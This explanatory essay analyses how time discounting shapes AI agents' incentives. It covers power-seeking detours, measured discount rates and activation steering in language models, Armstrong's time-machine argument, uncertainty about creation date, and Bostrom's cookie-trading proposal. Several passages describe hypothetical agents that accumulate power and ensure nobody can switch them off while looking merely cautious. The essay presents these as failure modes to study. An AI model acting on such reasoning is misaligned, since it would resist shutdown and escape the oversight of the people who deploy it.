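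The protection depends on the exponential form. With a hyperbolic weight of 1/(1+t), where t is in seconds, a delay of 100 seconds divides the prize by only 101. The delay would have to reach about 10^30 seconds to cancel the prize. If the weight levels off at a floor, no delay gives protection unless the floor is below 10^−30.

A small model gives the general condition. An agent can earn u at every step, or spend n steps earning nothing while it gains control that multiplies its later earnings by M. With a discount factor of γ per step, ordinary work is worth u/(1−γ) and the detour is worth γ^n · M · u/(1−γ). The agent therefore seeks control if:

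n < ln(M) / ln(1/γ)

For M = 1,000, the longest worthwhile detour is 65 steps if γ is 0.9 and 687 steps if γ is 0.99.

The same reasoning applies when the agent's goal is unknown. Suppose the agent can settle immediately in one end state, or spend n steps reaching a position where it can choose among 99 others. We can model the unknown goal by assigning each end state a random value between 0 and 1, which the agent receives at every step after arriving. It takes the detour if γ^n times the best of the 99 values exceeds the value of the nearby state. The best of the 99 averages 0.99, so the probability of a detour is 0.99γ^n.

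| Discount factor per step | One-step detour | Ten-step detour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 98% | 90% |
| 0.9 | 89% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.1% |

Most goals favour keeping options open if the agent is patient. Under a steep discount, almost no goals favour the slow detour, but half still favour the fast one. Real training doesn't draw goals at random, so these proportions are not forecasts.

The proposal has other gaps. The 100-half-life limit assumes that a takeover competes with ordinary work. An agent with spare capacity might be able to start a slow plan without reducing its current output, and then even a weight of 10^−40 is enough to justify it. Growth in small steps can cause the same problem. If expanding a factory also produces more paperclips within seconds, the agent expands it for those paperclips and gains power as a by-product. When growth does compete with production, it is worthwhile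 only if the agent's power grows faster than the discount shrinks the value of future paperclips. With a half-life of one second, its power would have to more than double every second.

A steep discount also makes an agent almost ignore late harms. With a half-life of one day, an agent would accept a billion units of harm in 30 days to gain one unit today. An agent with a half-life of a tenth of a second would throw a brick for fun even if the brick would land on its own head two seconds later. Threats of punishment or correction many half-lives away would barely influence either agent. Steep discounting therefore gives up protection against careless damage in exchange for protection against patient scheming. Which protection matters more depends on what the agent can do within a few half-lives.

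An exponential discounter has no obvious reason to make itself more patient, because the benefits would arrive too late for it to value them much. Its developers have more reason to do so, because an agent that ignores next month can't do much useful work, and competitors may build one that plans further ahead. They could lengthen the half-life gradually as they gain confidence. But good behaviour with a half-life of an hour is weak evidence of good behaviour with a half-life of a month, because the longer half-life makes new plans worthwhile.

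### A training discount is not a preference

All of this assumes that the designer can write the discount into the agent's utility function. Developers of learning systems usually control the training process instead. In reinforcement learning, the discount factor determines how much credit an action gets for rewards that arrive later in training. It applies to steps of the training task and doesn't directly determine how the finished system values the year 2050.

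The discount factor used in training may not match how much the trained system's advice favours the long term. A developer might train an AI financial adviser with a factor of 0, so that only the immediate rating of each answer counts. If the raters approve of long-term saving, the system learns to recommend it. Another developer might use a factor of 0.999 with raters who like quick profits, and get a system that recommends quick profits.

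A comment on Goetz's post gives a deeper reason why an AI's behaviour may not match its horizon. Some learning algorithms train an estimate of all the reward that will follow from a situation. A system that only maximises a perfect estimate behaves exactly like one that plans for the whole future. For example, a chess program that looks only one move ahead can still play for the endgame if it scores each position by the chance of winning from there. An AI with a very short horizon could also seek power if training had taught it to value money or access for its own sake.

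### What researchers have measured

Researchers therefore have to infer a trained system's time preferences from its behaviour. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked language models to choose between $1,000 now and a sum between $500 and $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the delayed sum that the model valued as much as $1,000 now. If that sum was $2,000, the discount weight at that delay was 0.5.

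A hyperbolic curve closely fitted the weights that OpenAI's GPT-4o placed on future value, while an exponential curve fitted them poorly. Among the models tested, the hyperbolic fit improved and the exponential fit worsened as scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, increased. The main analysis excluded models whose answers did not produce a consistent curve. Mazeika and colleagues infer that larger models place considerable weight on future value.

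Five years of data can't establish how a model would act on the next century, because discount curves that look similar over five years can differ greatly later. If a hyperbolic and an exponential discount both reach 0.5 after five years, their weights halfway there are 0.67 and 0.71, so an experimenter needs careful measurements to tell them apart. After 100 years, the hyperbolic weight is about 50,000 times larger. Nobody has shown that the model has a settled attitude to the next century at all.

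A later test, *EconEvals* (2025), found a different pattern. It told 16 language models to choose for a user between $100 now and a larger sum after a month, six months, a year or five years. It repeated each question 20 times, swapping the order of the options half the time, and calculated the annual interest rate that best matched the choices. An exponential discounter would have the same rate at every delay, while a hyperbolic discounter's rate would fall as the delay grew.

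| Model | 1 month | 6 months | 1 year | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 6.4% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 24.8% | 12.4% | 12.0% | 9.0% |
| o4-mini | 3.1% | 4.1% | 3.7% | 4.7% |
| GPT-5 | 5.4% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 4.9% |

GPT-5 is more capable than GPT-4o but comes close to exponential discounting, which doesn't fit a simple trend towards hyperbolic discounting in more capable models. GPT-4o's rate does fall, but almost entirely between one month and six. *EconEvals* suggests that models may allow for the inconvenience of having to wait at all. A fixed charge of about 60 cents on $100 would raise a rate of 5.7% to 12.7% over one month but would hardly matter over five years.

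These rates probably reflect the models' judgments about what is sensible for a user more than their own preferences. When the prompt specified an interest rate, 15 of the models applied it with accuracies between 94% and 100%. Still, the rates were not just noise, because adding any of 36 names for the user changed them little in the six models tested, and the choice of model explained 97.9% of the variation.

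In other experiments, models' choices were much less regular. Discounting predicts that a model will choose the later reward more often as the payoff rises or the delay shrinks, but most models in *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) did not show this regular pattern. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) used a standard questionnaire and found hyperbolic discount rates three to eight times lower than those of a human comparison group. They then tested whether 30 models could respect a deadline when choosing between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years. If the money was needed within one to five years, only the smaller sum would arrive in time.

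Rios-Sialer and colleagues studied a small model, Qwen3-4B, in detail and found that it chose the impossible option about half the time, depending largely on which option came first. Only leading commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and the Claude family, chose correctly at least 95% of the time, and the smaller Claude models did so using a crude rule that failed at longer horizons. A low measured discount rate doesn't show that a model is planning for the long term, since Qwen3-4B often preferred the distant reward even when it was useless.

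Prompts can change a language model's time preferences. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-Reasoner chose later options when the prompt encouraged them to focus on the future. Researchers can also alter the model's internal activity directly. In *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Mráz and Shenk (2026) measured the average difference in Qwen3-32B's internal activity between short-term and long-term answers to the same questions, then added or subtracted that difference while the model answered new questions.

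In one test, a user asked a model whether to take one sum now or another after a delay of between an hour and ten years. Without steering, the model on average recommended waiting once the later sum was 2.67 times the immediate one. Strong steering towards the short term raised this threshold to 8.34, and strong steering towards the long term lowered it to 1.12. For a ten-year delay, the two thresholds differed by a factor of more than 56. The true gap may be larger, because under short-term steering the model still recommended the immediate sum when the later one was 100 times as large, the most the test offered. Random changes of the same size had smaller and less consistent effects.

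Mráz and Shenk tested the steered model on 180 travel-planning tasks. Moderate long-term steering helped it satisfy more common-sense constraints, while short-term steering made it perform worse. The added direction may represent more than time, since the long-term answers in training were also more abstract and preventive. Still, it seems that shortening a trained model's horizon this way to make it safer would also damage skills that its users want.

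### Impatience that comes from poor foresight

Even a clean hyperbolic curve would not prove that an agent cares less about later rewards. Gabaix and Laibson (2017), in *Myopia and Discounting*, describe an agent that values all times equally but can only guess how good a future event will be. It imagines the event and gets a noisy signal s of its value. It also knows the average value μ of events of that kind. A good Bayesian, who updates beliefs by the rules of probability, combines the two:

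estimate = μ + D(t) · (s − μ), where D(t) = 1 / (1 + noise variance / variance of true values)

The noisier the signal, the more the agent relies on the average. If the variance of the noise grows in proportion to the delay, D(t) becomes 1/(1+αt), which is the hyperbolic discount. Here α is the variance of the noise at a delay of one period, divided by the variance of the true values. With α = 0.1 a year and μ = 0, the agent estimates a reward of 10 units ten years away at 5 on average, so it chooses 6 units today instead, even though it has no time preference.

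Such an agent also reverses its choices, because it sees a reward more clearly as the reward approaches. Unlike the hyperbolic discounter with a moving now, it has no wish to bind its later selves, because they will know more than it does. The formula also implies that delay makes a below-average reward more attractive, whereas a time preference would make it less attractive. If μ is 5, for example, a reward worth 2 looks on average like 3.5 from ten years away. An experimenter could use such rewards to tell poor foresight from impatience.

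Gabaix and Laibson cite an experiment in which monkeys appeared to discount at 10% a second in an abstract computer task, but showed very little discounting when the task resembled foraging. Their theory predicts that agents become more patient as they gain experience or have more time to think. The evidence from language models is mixed. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that reasoning step by step made a small Qwen model more biased towards the present and a larger one more patient. In *EconEvals*, Gemini 3 Pro Preview was among the best models at difficult economic tasks and among the least patient.

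An agent with a steep discount in its utility function stays short-sighted however well it predicts the future. But if an agent only seems short-sighted because its forecasts are poor, it will plan further ahead as they improve. This difference matters for safety because slow plans for gaining power will then become attractive to the second agent, even though its goals haven't changed.

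## Why would an exponential discounter look for a way into the past?

An agent with a steep exponential discount ignores the distant future because it gives outcomes less weight the later they occur. The same discount gives the past more weight than the present, so if the agent had some chance of travelling back in time, it could act where outcomes count for more. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, concluded in a 2015 LessWrong post, *Continually-adjusted discounted preferences*, that such an agent would eventually drop its ordinary work and search for a time machine.

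Carl Shulman, who also found the loophole in Goetz's argument, had suggested something similar years earlier. Eliezer Yudkowsky reported in *against discount rates* (2008) Shulman's suggestion that an AI with a 5% discount rate would have a nearly infinite incentive to spend everything on trying to travel back in time, perhaps by hunting for wormholes. Yudkowsky presented this as a reason not to discount at all. Armstrong also thinks agents shouldn't discount, but accepts that some designs may need a discount as a practical tool.

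### When the search begins

Suppose an agent can do a piece of work now, or give it up for a chance p of going back n years and doing it then. If the yearly discount factor is γ, the work is worth γ^(−n) times as much n years earlier. The agent therefore tries to go back if p · γ^(−n) is greater than 1, which means:

p > γ^n

Armstrong supposes that p is 0.1%. The table shows how far back the agent must be able to go for the attempt to be worthwhile, at this probability and two much smaller ones.

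| Chance of getting back | Discount of 1% a year | 10% a year | 90% a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 687 years | 66 years | 3 seconds |
| One in a trillion | 2,749 years | 262 years | 12 seconds |
| 10^−103 | 23,600 years | 2,251 years | 103 seconds |

One commenter objected that 0.1% was too high by hundreds of orders of magnitude. Armstrong replied that the only person he had asked, Anders Sandberg, gave 1% as a first estimate, and that the exact figure hardly matters because exponential shrinkage soon makes up the difference. At 10% a year, shrinkage makes up a factor of ten every 22 years, so lowering the probability by 100 orders of magnitude adds only about 2,200 years, less than the 10,000 Armstrong guessed.

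This undermines steep discounting as a safety measure, because the weight of the date the agent hopes to reach doesn't depend on when it sets out. If taking over the world would improve its chance of reaching the past, needing six months to do so wouldn't deter it. It would lose only the ordinary work it could have done in those months, and nearly all of that work has negligible weight.

### How far back do the weights go?

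The age at which the agent starts to search depends on how its designer weighted the past. Suppose everything before the agent's creation has a weight of zero. On its first day, the agent has nothing to gain by going back. At age 30, it could gain at most a factor of 24 by returning to its first day, which is too little to justify a search with a 0.1% chance of success, and it doesn't start to search until about 66.

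If the weights run back indefinitely, the agent has a reason to search for a way into the past from the moment it is switched on, because it values every earlier date more than today. *against discount rates* shows how quickly the weights grow with an example in which, at a discount rate of 5% a year, saving the philosopher Giordano Bruno from being burned in 1600 would be worth burning 1,226,786,652 people in 2008.

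The big bang is much further back. *Our Place in a Vast Universe* (2008) uses an age of 13.7 billion years for the universe. At 10% a year, the weight of the big bang relative to today is:

0.9^(−13,700,000,000) ≈ 10^630,000,000

This number would fill about 210,000 pages at 3,000 digits a page. The agent would prefer an equal amount of ordinary work today only if its chance of reaching the big bang and doing something useful there were smaller than about 10^−630,000,000.

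Nothing could survive at the big bang, so one commenter suggested that the traveller aim for the earliest time it could reasonably expect to survive. The discounter would take more risk than that, accepting a thousandfold lower chance of survival to arrive 66 years earlier.

### Rescaling the function changes nothing

The agent would make the same choices if we set the weight to 1 at the big bang instead of today and let it fall from there. No weight would then be greater than 1, and the weights for all of history would add up to 10. The agent would still prefer a 10^−1,000 chance of doing one unit of work at the big bang to doing the same work today.

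| Where the weight equals 1 | Value of working today | Value of the attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 1 | 10^629,999,000 |
| The big bang | 10^−630,000,000 | 10^−1,000 |

In both rows, the attempt is worth 10^629,999,000 times as much as the work. Only the ratios between weights affect behaviour, so a designer can't solve the problem by limiting how large the weights get. The agent's choice depends on how far the weights fall between the earliest date it might reach and the present.

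The learning agent in *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) divides its discounted rewards by a normalising factor at every step, which doesn't affect its choices either. Unlike Armstrong's agent, it adds up only the rewards from its current step onwards, and it weights them by its own step count rather than by the date. If it entered a time machine at step 1,000 and came out in the Middle Ages, its next reward would have the weight of step 1,001, so the discount would give it no reason to go. Armstrong's argument applies to agents that discount by the date in the world, such as one that values the number of paperclips in existence each year and gives earlier years more weight.

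### Does the search have to be frantic?

Armstrong imagines the agent searching frantically for a way into the past. A commenter objected that p should be the amount by which an hour of research increases the agent's chance of getting back, rather than the probability that time travel is possible. Even if time travel is possible, the extra hour gains nothing if the agent would never discover it, or would be just as likely to discover it without that hour.

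The correction is right, but it keeps the agent at its ordinary work only for a while. If an hour of research adds a one-in-a-trillion chance of finding a way into the past, an agent whose weights start at its creation begins to search at age 262 instead of 66. If the weights extend back to the big bang, a factor of a trillion makes no practical difference.

The correction does change how the search would look. As the commenter pointed out, studying physics may not be the best way to speed up the discovery. The agent might do better to gather resources first and make sure nobody can switch it off. It can take centuries to do this because the past it wants to reach loses no value in the meantime. For a long time, an observer might see only a very cautious agent that keeps accumulating power.

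The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Time Machines* (2004, revised 2024) concludes that nobody has conclusively proved time machines impossible. However, the machines physicists study would not take anyone to the big bang. They would bend spacetime until a traveller's path loops back on itself, and they could not send a traveller to a time before they began operating. If someone switched on such a machine in 2040, a traveller from 2140 could return to 2040 but not to 2039.

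Even this limited machine would interest the discounter. At a discount rate of 10% a year, going back a century multiplies the value of the discounter's work by about 38,000. The discounter would also have a reason to switch the machine on soon, because each year's delay cuts the value of work done at the earliest reachable date by a tenth.

An exponential discounter whose weights extend back to the big bang would rather have a 10^−1,000 chance of finding a natural route to the beginning of the universe than a machine certain to take it back a century. Its choices would therefore depend almost entirely on the physical theories that allow the longest trips into the past, however unlikely those theories are.

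Some everyday evidence counts against long trips. One commenter on *against discount rates* asked where the visitors from the future are. Another recalled an argument from finance that time travel would drive interest rates to zero, presumably because travellers could invest in the past and collect in the future. Both are reasons to lower p, but a trip 131 years longer would offset even a millionfold reduction.

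### Would an agent without a discount do the same?

Several commenters thought it sensible for the agent to want to go back in time, since an early start is useful to almost anyone. It leaves more time to invest and lets the traveller reach more of the universe.

We can estimate how much an early start is worth without a discount. The universe is expanding, so some galaxies are already too far away to reach. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) calculates that a traveller leaving today at the speed of light could reach places up to 16.6 billion light years away, measured by today's distances. *A Map of the Universe* puts the edge of the observable universe at 14 billion parsecs, or about 46 billion light years. Light that left our location soon after the big bang is now that far away and can still cover another 16.6 billion light years. A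 traveller who started then could therefore reach about 62 billion light years, and so roughly 50 times the volume that one leaving today could reach.

An agent that values all times equally and wants as many stars as possible would thus give up everything for the trip only if its chance of success were above about 2%, which is higher than both Armstrong's 0.1% and Sandberg's 1%. The discounter would give up everything for a chance with hundreds of millions of zeros after the decimal point. Compound growth doesn't make the first agent as willing as the discounter, because an investment made in the distant past must also stop growing when it runs out of matter within reach.

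Agents without a discount can have a similar problem with the future. One commenter on *against discount rates* asked whether such an AI would have an infinite incentive to escape the universe before usable energy runs out. It seems it would, if its utility had no upper limit and it gave any chance to living forever somewhere else. Removing the discount removes the special incentive to reach the past, but it does not stop an agent from chasing tiny chances of enormous rewards.

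### A probability of zero

An agent that gives time travel a probability of exactly zero has no reason to look for it, since zero times any weight is zero. Armstrong hopes that his readers, "as good Bayesians", won't give this answer. Yudkowsky's *0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities* (2008) explains why. On a scale where each factor of ten in the odds counts as 10 decibels of evidence, a probability of 0.1% is at about −30 decibels and zero is at minus infinity, so no finite amount of evidence can take a reasoner from one to the other. A finite amount of evidence against time travel could outweigh the weight the agent gives to the big bang, but it would take about 6.3 billion decibels.

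The commenter who thought 0.1% far too high said that his own probability was 0% to any reasonable rounding precision. This is harmless for a person, but the discounter's choices depend on the digits that rounding removes. The usual double-precision format treats any number below about 10^−324 as zero, so very small chances would disappear. It also can't hold numbers above about 10^308, and at 10% a year the weights pass that limit about 6,700 years back. The agent's behaviour could then depend on how its programmers chose to store numbers.

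A designer can also rule out time travel. In Lattimore and Hutter's model, an action can affect only present and later rewards, so the agent can't represent a route into the past. This removes the motive, but it also gives the agent a belief that no evidence could correct. It also doesn't help an agent that is unsure of the date and might already be in an early period.

### If the past is infinite

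The argument so far assumes that the universe has a beginning. A commenter noted that searching would be more valuable if the universe is older than we think, and that any probability of an infinite past might make that value infinite. At a discount rate of 10% a year, adding 100 million years to the age of the universe would multiply the weight of its first moment by more than 10^4,000,000.

With an infinite past, the expected value of the search is a sum over all the dates the agent might reach:

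Σ p(n) · γ^(−n)

Here p(n) is the chance of arriving n years back. The sum is finite only if p(n) eventually shrinks faster than the weights grow. With γ at 0.9, the sum is finite if p(n) halves with every extra year, but infinite if p(n) falls by only 5% a year. If the sum is infinite, every action that leaves the agent a similar chance of reaching the past has infinite expected value, so the agent can't use expected utility to choose between those actions.

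Another commenter compared this to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger promises such a huge reward that even a tiny chance of it seems worth paying for. The first commenter thought the comparison was wrong because the mugger can choose a reward that exploits how the victim already assigns probabilities, whereas nobody picks the age of the universe to exploit the discounter. That difference is real, but the sum still doesn't converge, because in both cases the possible rewards grow faster than their probabilities shrink.

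### Why the agent would not consider this a mistake

Being rational would not lead the agent to correct this odd behaviour, because, as Armstrong points out, the behaviour is time-consistent. Suppose the agent whose weights start at its creation considers, on its first day, what it should do in a hundred years. A unit of ordinary work in year 100 is worth 0.000027 by its first-day weights. A 0.1% chance of returning to the first day and doing the work there is worth 0.001, or 38 times as much. The young agent therefore wants its older self to search for a way back, and since the older self always agrees, the agent never reverses its plan.

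An agent with an exponential discount in its utility function has no reason to cut off the weights it gives to the past, because by its current weights it would be giving up almost all the value it could hope to produce. One commenter expected self-modifying agents to soon correct their discounting where it got in the way of their goals, as investors do when a little education teaches them to wait longer for returns. But the investors are changing how they pursue a goal they already had, while the agent's weights are part of its goal. Someone outside could still change them, and Armstrong's own remedy is for the designers to keep cutting off the weights for the past.

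## Why would an agent act as if it had been created extremely early?

An agent that rules out time travel can still act as if it were in the distant past if it is unsure of the date. The discounter in *Continually-adjusted discounted preferences* knew what year it was and wanted to get to an earlier one. Another agent might think there is a small chance that it is already in an earlier year, because it was created long before its records suggest. An exponential discount gives far more weight to what it does in that case. It may therefore plan mainly for a possibility that it considers almost certainly false.

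### One chance in a billion

Suppose all the evidence tells an agent that it came into existence in 2030. It counts its discount from a fixed calendar date, at a continuous rate of 1% a year, so work done n years earlier has e^(0.01n) times the weight. It also gives one chance in a billion to having come into existence 3,000 years earlier, around 970 BC. In that case its work has e^30 times the weight, or about 10 trillion times. Multiplying by the probability gives:

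10^−9 × e^30 ≈ 10,700

The early case outweighs the likely one by about 10,000 to 1. Suppose one project would produce 5,000 units of value if the year is 2030 and nothing if it is 970 BC, while another would produce nothing if the year is 2030 and one unit if it is 970 BC. The agent chooses the second project, even though it believes the year is almost certainly 2030.

An equal chance of having been created 3,000 years later than it seems would not balance this. Work done then has e^(−30) times the weight, so the agent can ignore that possibility. The earlier dates therefore dominate its decisions even when its uncertainty is symmetrical in years.

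The same lopsidedness affects ordinary choices on a smaller scale. At 1% a year, a prize that is certain to arrive in 50 years has a weight of 0.61. A coin toss between getting it now and getting it in 100 years has an average weight of 0.68, so the discounter prefers the gamble. In *Time Lotteries and Stochastic Impatience*, DeJarnette, Dillenberger and colleagues (2020) state that anyone who maximises expected discounted utility must be risk-seeking about the date of a fixed prize. Almost all participants in their experiment, which used real incentives, violated this rule. Most people apparently do not treat uncertain dates this way, which may be why the formula's consequences for an AI seem so strange.

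An agent has reason not to dismiss the early case entirely, because it might exist much earlier than seems probable. In *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) describes three ways this could happen. The agent might be living in a simulation, run by a civilisation in an earlier age, in which the year appears to be 2030. It might have "materialized spontaneously from primordial goo", with its memories of later history arising by the same accident. Or the rate of time might have some surprising measure, so that fewer years separate the agent from its reference date than its clocks indicate.

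### How quickly must the doubts fade?

The agent has to consider every earlier date on which it might have been created. As with the dates a time traveller might reach, the total expected value is finite only if the probability of earlier dates falls faster than their weight rises. At a discount rate of 1% a year, the weight doubles with every 69 years further back, so a probability that halves at regular intervals has to keep halving more often than that.

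The table shows probability multiplied by weight for three patterns of doubt.

| Years earlier | Probability halves every 50 years | Probability halves every 100 years | Probability falls as 1/n² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.68 | 1.4 | 0.00027 |
| 1,000 | 0.021 | 22 | 0.022 |
| 3,000 | 0.0000093 | 10,000 | 1.2 million |
| 10,000 | 10^−17 | 2 × 10^13 | 3 × 10^35 |

Only the first pattern gives a finite total. The third seems to cause no problem over the first few centuries, but if a probability falls more slowly than an exponential, the weights eventually grow faster than it shrinks.

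As the supposed creation date moves further back, its probability falls at first and then levels off at some tiny value, while the weights keep growing. It falls at first because large dating errors are rarer than small ones, as when a laboratory dating a piece of wood is much less likely to be wrong by 3,000 years than by 30. It levels off because the agent's whole record of history might be fabricated. If it is, a gap of 3,000 years is hardly less likely than a gap of 300, because the fabricator could have written in any date.

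A first moment of time limits how early the agent can exist, so the expected value is finite. But the earliest epochs may still dominate it. Suppose the agent spreads its one-in-a-billion doubt evenly over the 13.7 billion years since the big bang. Weights at the big bang are then about 10^59,500,000 times today's, and 99.995% of the expected value from the doubtful cases comes from the first thousand years. If no agent could exist so soon, the first thousand years in which one could exist dominate instead, so the agent's plans still depend on conditions at the earliest time it considers possible.

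History may extend back before the big bang. Many cosmologists think that our universe emerged from inflation, a phase of extremely rapid expansion. In *Eternal inflation and its implications*, the physicist Alan Guth describes a theorem showing that, under plausible assumptions, the inflating region must have a boundary in the past. He adds that the theorem does not prove there was a unique beginning or set an upper limit on the length of all the paths leading back from a given point. An agent that doesn't know how much history came before the big bang has to average over the possible lengths, and whether that average is finite depends on the same condition.

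### When the effect disappears

The effect depends on the agent having something to gain in the early case. The example assumed equal stakes, but the agent would return to its ordinary plans if it could achieve less than about a ten-thousandth as much in 970 BC as in 2030. A chance arrangement of matter that falls apart after a second can achieve very little. An agent in a simulation may also have little at stake, unless it values simulated objects or can influence the world outside. An agent that really existed earlier, however, might achieve more because of its early start.

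Smaller stakes at early dates remove the effect at all distances only if the product of probability, stakes and weight keeps falling as the agent looks further back. If stakes are a thousand times smaller at every early date, a creation date another 690 years earlier makes up the difference. The weighting also changes the agent's behaviour only if the best plan differs between the cases. If making paperclips in the ordinary way is the best plan in both 2030 and 970 BC, the agent does that whatever weights it uses.

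The effect also requires a discount measured from the same date in both cases. Suppose the agent instead measures it from its own creation at time c, giving time t a weight of e^(−r(t−c)). If it was created 3,000 years earlier than it thinks, c and t both move back 3,000 years, so t − c is unchanged. The agent's first year of work has the same weight in both cases, so the early case counts only in proportion to its probability of one in a billion. The age-dependent discount functions that Lattimore and Hutter allow have this property, whatever their shape.

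An agent that discounts from its creation date but is unsure of its age can act as if it were young. Suppose engineers restore an AI from a backup, and it thinks it is equally likely to have run for 10 years or 510 years. At a discount rate of 1% a year, it gives the coming years e^5, or about 148, times as much weight if it is 10 years old as if it is 510. It will therefore act almost as if it were certain to be 10.

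Bostrom's warning about early creation depends on the zero point being fixed at a particular time. If the zero point instead moves with the present, he expects the agent to concentrate on scenarios where it can have a large impact soon, unless its discount function also extends to earlier times.

Evidence of the date can also remove the effect, but it has to be very strong. In the example, the agent would need evidence 10,000 times more probable in 2030 than in 970 BC just to give the two dates equal weight in its decisions. For a creation date 6,000 years back with the same initial probability, the evidence would have to be about 10^17 times more probable in 2030. A simulation could reproduce most such evidence, including calendars, star positions and radioactive decay. Only observations that could not occur at any earlier date would remove the effect no matter how far back the possible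 creation date is. Programming the agent to treat its date as certain has the same drawback as programming it to rule out time travel.

Even conclusive evidence that it was created later may not stop an updateless agent from acting as if it had been created extremely early. Such an agent picks the policy that is best by its prior beliefs, without first discarding possibilities that its observations exclude. Its policy for 2030 could still affect an earlier age if someone living then predicted it and acted on the prediction.

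### Objects that someone else made early

An agent may also value things that others make. Suppose it wants paperclips to exist, whoever makes them, and weights each one by its date of manufacture. Even if it is certain of its own date, it can still care enormously about whether anyone was making paperclips millions of years ago. It can't send those earlier makers instructions, but it might be able to trade with them.

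In acausal trade, two agents that cannot communicate predict each other's behaviour, and each does something the other wants because it expects the other to reciprocate. An early AI might work out that a later AI values paperclips, make a few, and expect the later AI to do something for it in return. The trade works only if each can predict the other well enough, and Bostrom notes that it also depends on acausal trade tending towards cooperation.

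Bostrom wanted to use this kind of trade as a fallback for AI safety, in case programming an AI to carry out humanity's considered wishes proved too difficult to do in time. His "Hail Mary" approach would give the AI a simpler goal that makes it follow the lead of other superintelligences that may exist elsewhere. If some of them have values close to ours, the result could be much better than if our AI pursued a badly specified goal.

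Bostrom proposes making the AI want "cookies". A cookie is a small object, such as a particular one-megabyte data file, that a superintelligence can build with very few resources. The AI might want at least one cookie in every region the size of the observable universe. It can't build cookies in distant regions itself, so it has a reason to give the superintelligences there some influence over its actions in exchange for building them. Those with human-friendly values could use their influence to have our AI look after people on Earth. Bostrom calls such a goal "porous" because it covers a large volume of space but leaves nearly all the resources in that volume free for other uses.

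He combines the cookie goal U₂ with the AI's main goal U₁. If U₁ is not negative, and we leave out a very small extra term, the formula is:

U = U₁ · (1 + w · U₂)

U₂ lies between 0 and 1 and could be the fraction of independently arising superintelligences that build a cookie. Suppose the main goal turns out to be making paperclips, the AI controls 10^11 galaxies, and w is 0.1. Persuading another 1% of superintelligences to build cookies multiplies the AI's utility by about 1.001, so it would give up as many as 100 million galaxies to do so. (Bostrom's own figure is a billion, which seems ten times too high for his formula.) Bostrom then assumes that other AIs capture 1% of the gains from trade, that 1% of them have any human-friendly values, and that those values make up 1% of each such AI's values. With the corrected figure, people would still get about a hundred galaxies.

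Counting only superintelligences that arose independently removes an incentive for them to copy themselves to gain influence. Bostrom also considers choosing trading partners by their origins. For example, if we knew how an AI's chance of having human-friendly values depends on how long after some evolutionary or historical milestone it was created, we could program our AI to trade with AIs created after a promising interval.

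Bostrom then asks whether a discount could also encourage trade. An AI that values early objects more would offer other AIs more in trade for having built them in the past. At a discount rate of 1% a year, it values an object made a century ago 2.7 times as much as one made today. The AI cannot make that older object itself, so it has a reason to bargain with an AI that could.

Bostrom warns that an exponential discount with a non-trivial yearly rate would make the AI "obsessed" with having the structures it values created extremely early. Suppose it can trade with one of two partners. The first has an even chance of having existed 1,000 years ago and probably shares many human values. The second has one chance in a trillion of having existed 10,000 years ago. If each would build one object, the first offer is worth 11,000 units and the second is worth 3 × 10^31, so the AI gives its influence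 to the second partner.

Bostrom sees two dangers in an AI acting as if it had been created extremely early. First, the AIs that could exist that early, if some unlikely hypothesis about time were true, would tend to have unusual values, so they would be less likely to ask for anything that helps people. Second, our AI would concentrate on highly improbable theories about the world and its own place in it, and could do things that seem extremist or bizarre to anyone with a more ordinary view of the world. To avoid both, he suggests exploring a discount that levels off towards the past, or one symmetrical around a chosen past date.

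Scoring cookies by an exponentially weighted fraction would leave the first danger in place. Nearly all of U₂ would depend on the earliest superintelligences, so the AI would still give them most of its influence. Cookies could never overwhelm the main goal, however, because U₂ could not exceed 1.

An AI that values objects more in a later age has less reason to trade for them, because it can save its resources, wait, and build the objects itself. Bostrom adds that if this preference grows exponentially, the AI may still want to trade with AIs that could survive cosmic decay for longer, or with AIs in parts of the multiverse that count as "later". Its behaviour would then be distorted in the same way as under a preference for early objects, but toward extremely late times.

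He also thinks a discount is worse than a porous goal at preventing waste. A superintelligence can satisfy the cookie goal locally by building one cookie, so further effort gains it nothing. If an AI instead wants as many early objects as possible, other AIs may compete to supply them until they have used as many resources on winning the trade as they expect to gain from it.

### The youngness paradox

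Cosmologists have met a similar problem when trying to calculate what a typical observer should see. In many versions of inflation, the rapid expansion always continues somewhere, because space in a high-energy state called a false vacuum expands faster than it decays. Wherever it decays, a new "pocket universe" forms, with its own big bang. Guth thinks inflation is almost always eternal in this sense and would therefore produce infinitely many pocket universes.

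With infinitely many universes, it is unclear what fraction has any given property. Guth illustrates this with the whole numbers. If we list them in the usual order and stop after many terms, about half are odd. If we instead write two odd numbers before each even one (1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4 and so on), the list still includes every number exactly once, but about two thirds of the terms are odd when we stop. A rule for counting in an infinite universe is called a measure, and different measures can give very different probabilities.

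An obvious measure extends a time coordinate through the whole inflating region and counts the universes that exist at a chosen time. The volume of false vacuum grows so fast that the number of pocket universes multiplies by about e^(10^37) every second. At any time, nearly all of them have only just formed, and Guth compares them to an "incredibly youth-dominated society". Old universes have larger volumes, but not by enough to make up for how few of them there are.

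Guth shows how peculiar the consequences are by asking whether our universe contains a civilisation more advanced than ours. Suppose that a civilisation needs some minimum time after its big bang to reach our level. Our universe must then be at least that old, and at least one second older if it also contains a civilisation one second ahead of us. Under this measure, universes old enough for our civilisation outnumber those old enough for the more advanced one by about e^(10^37) to 1. Guth thinks it more plausible that the measure is wrong than that nobody in the visible universe is even one second ahead of us.

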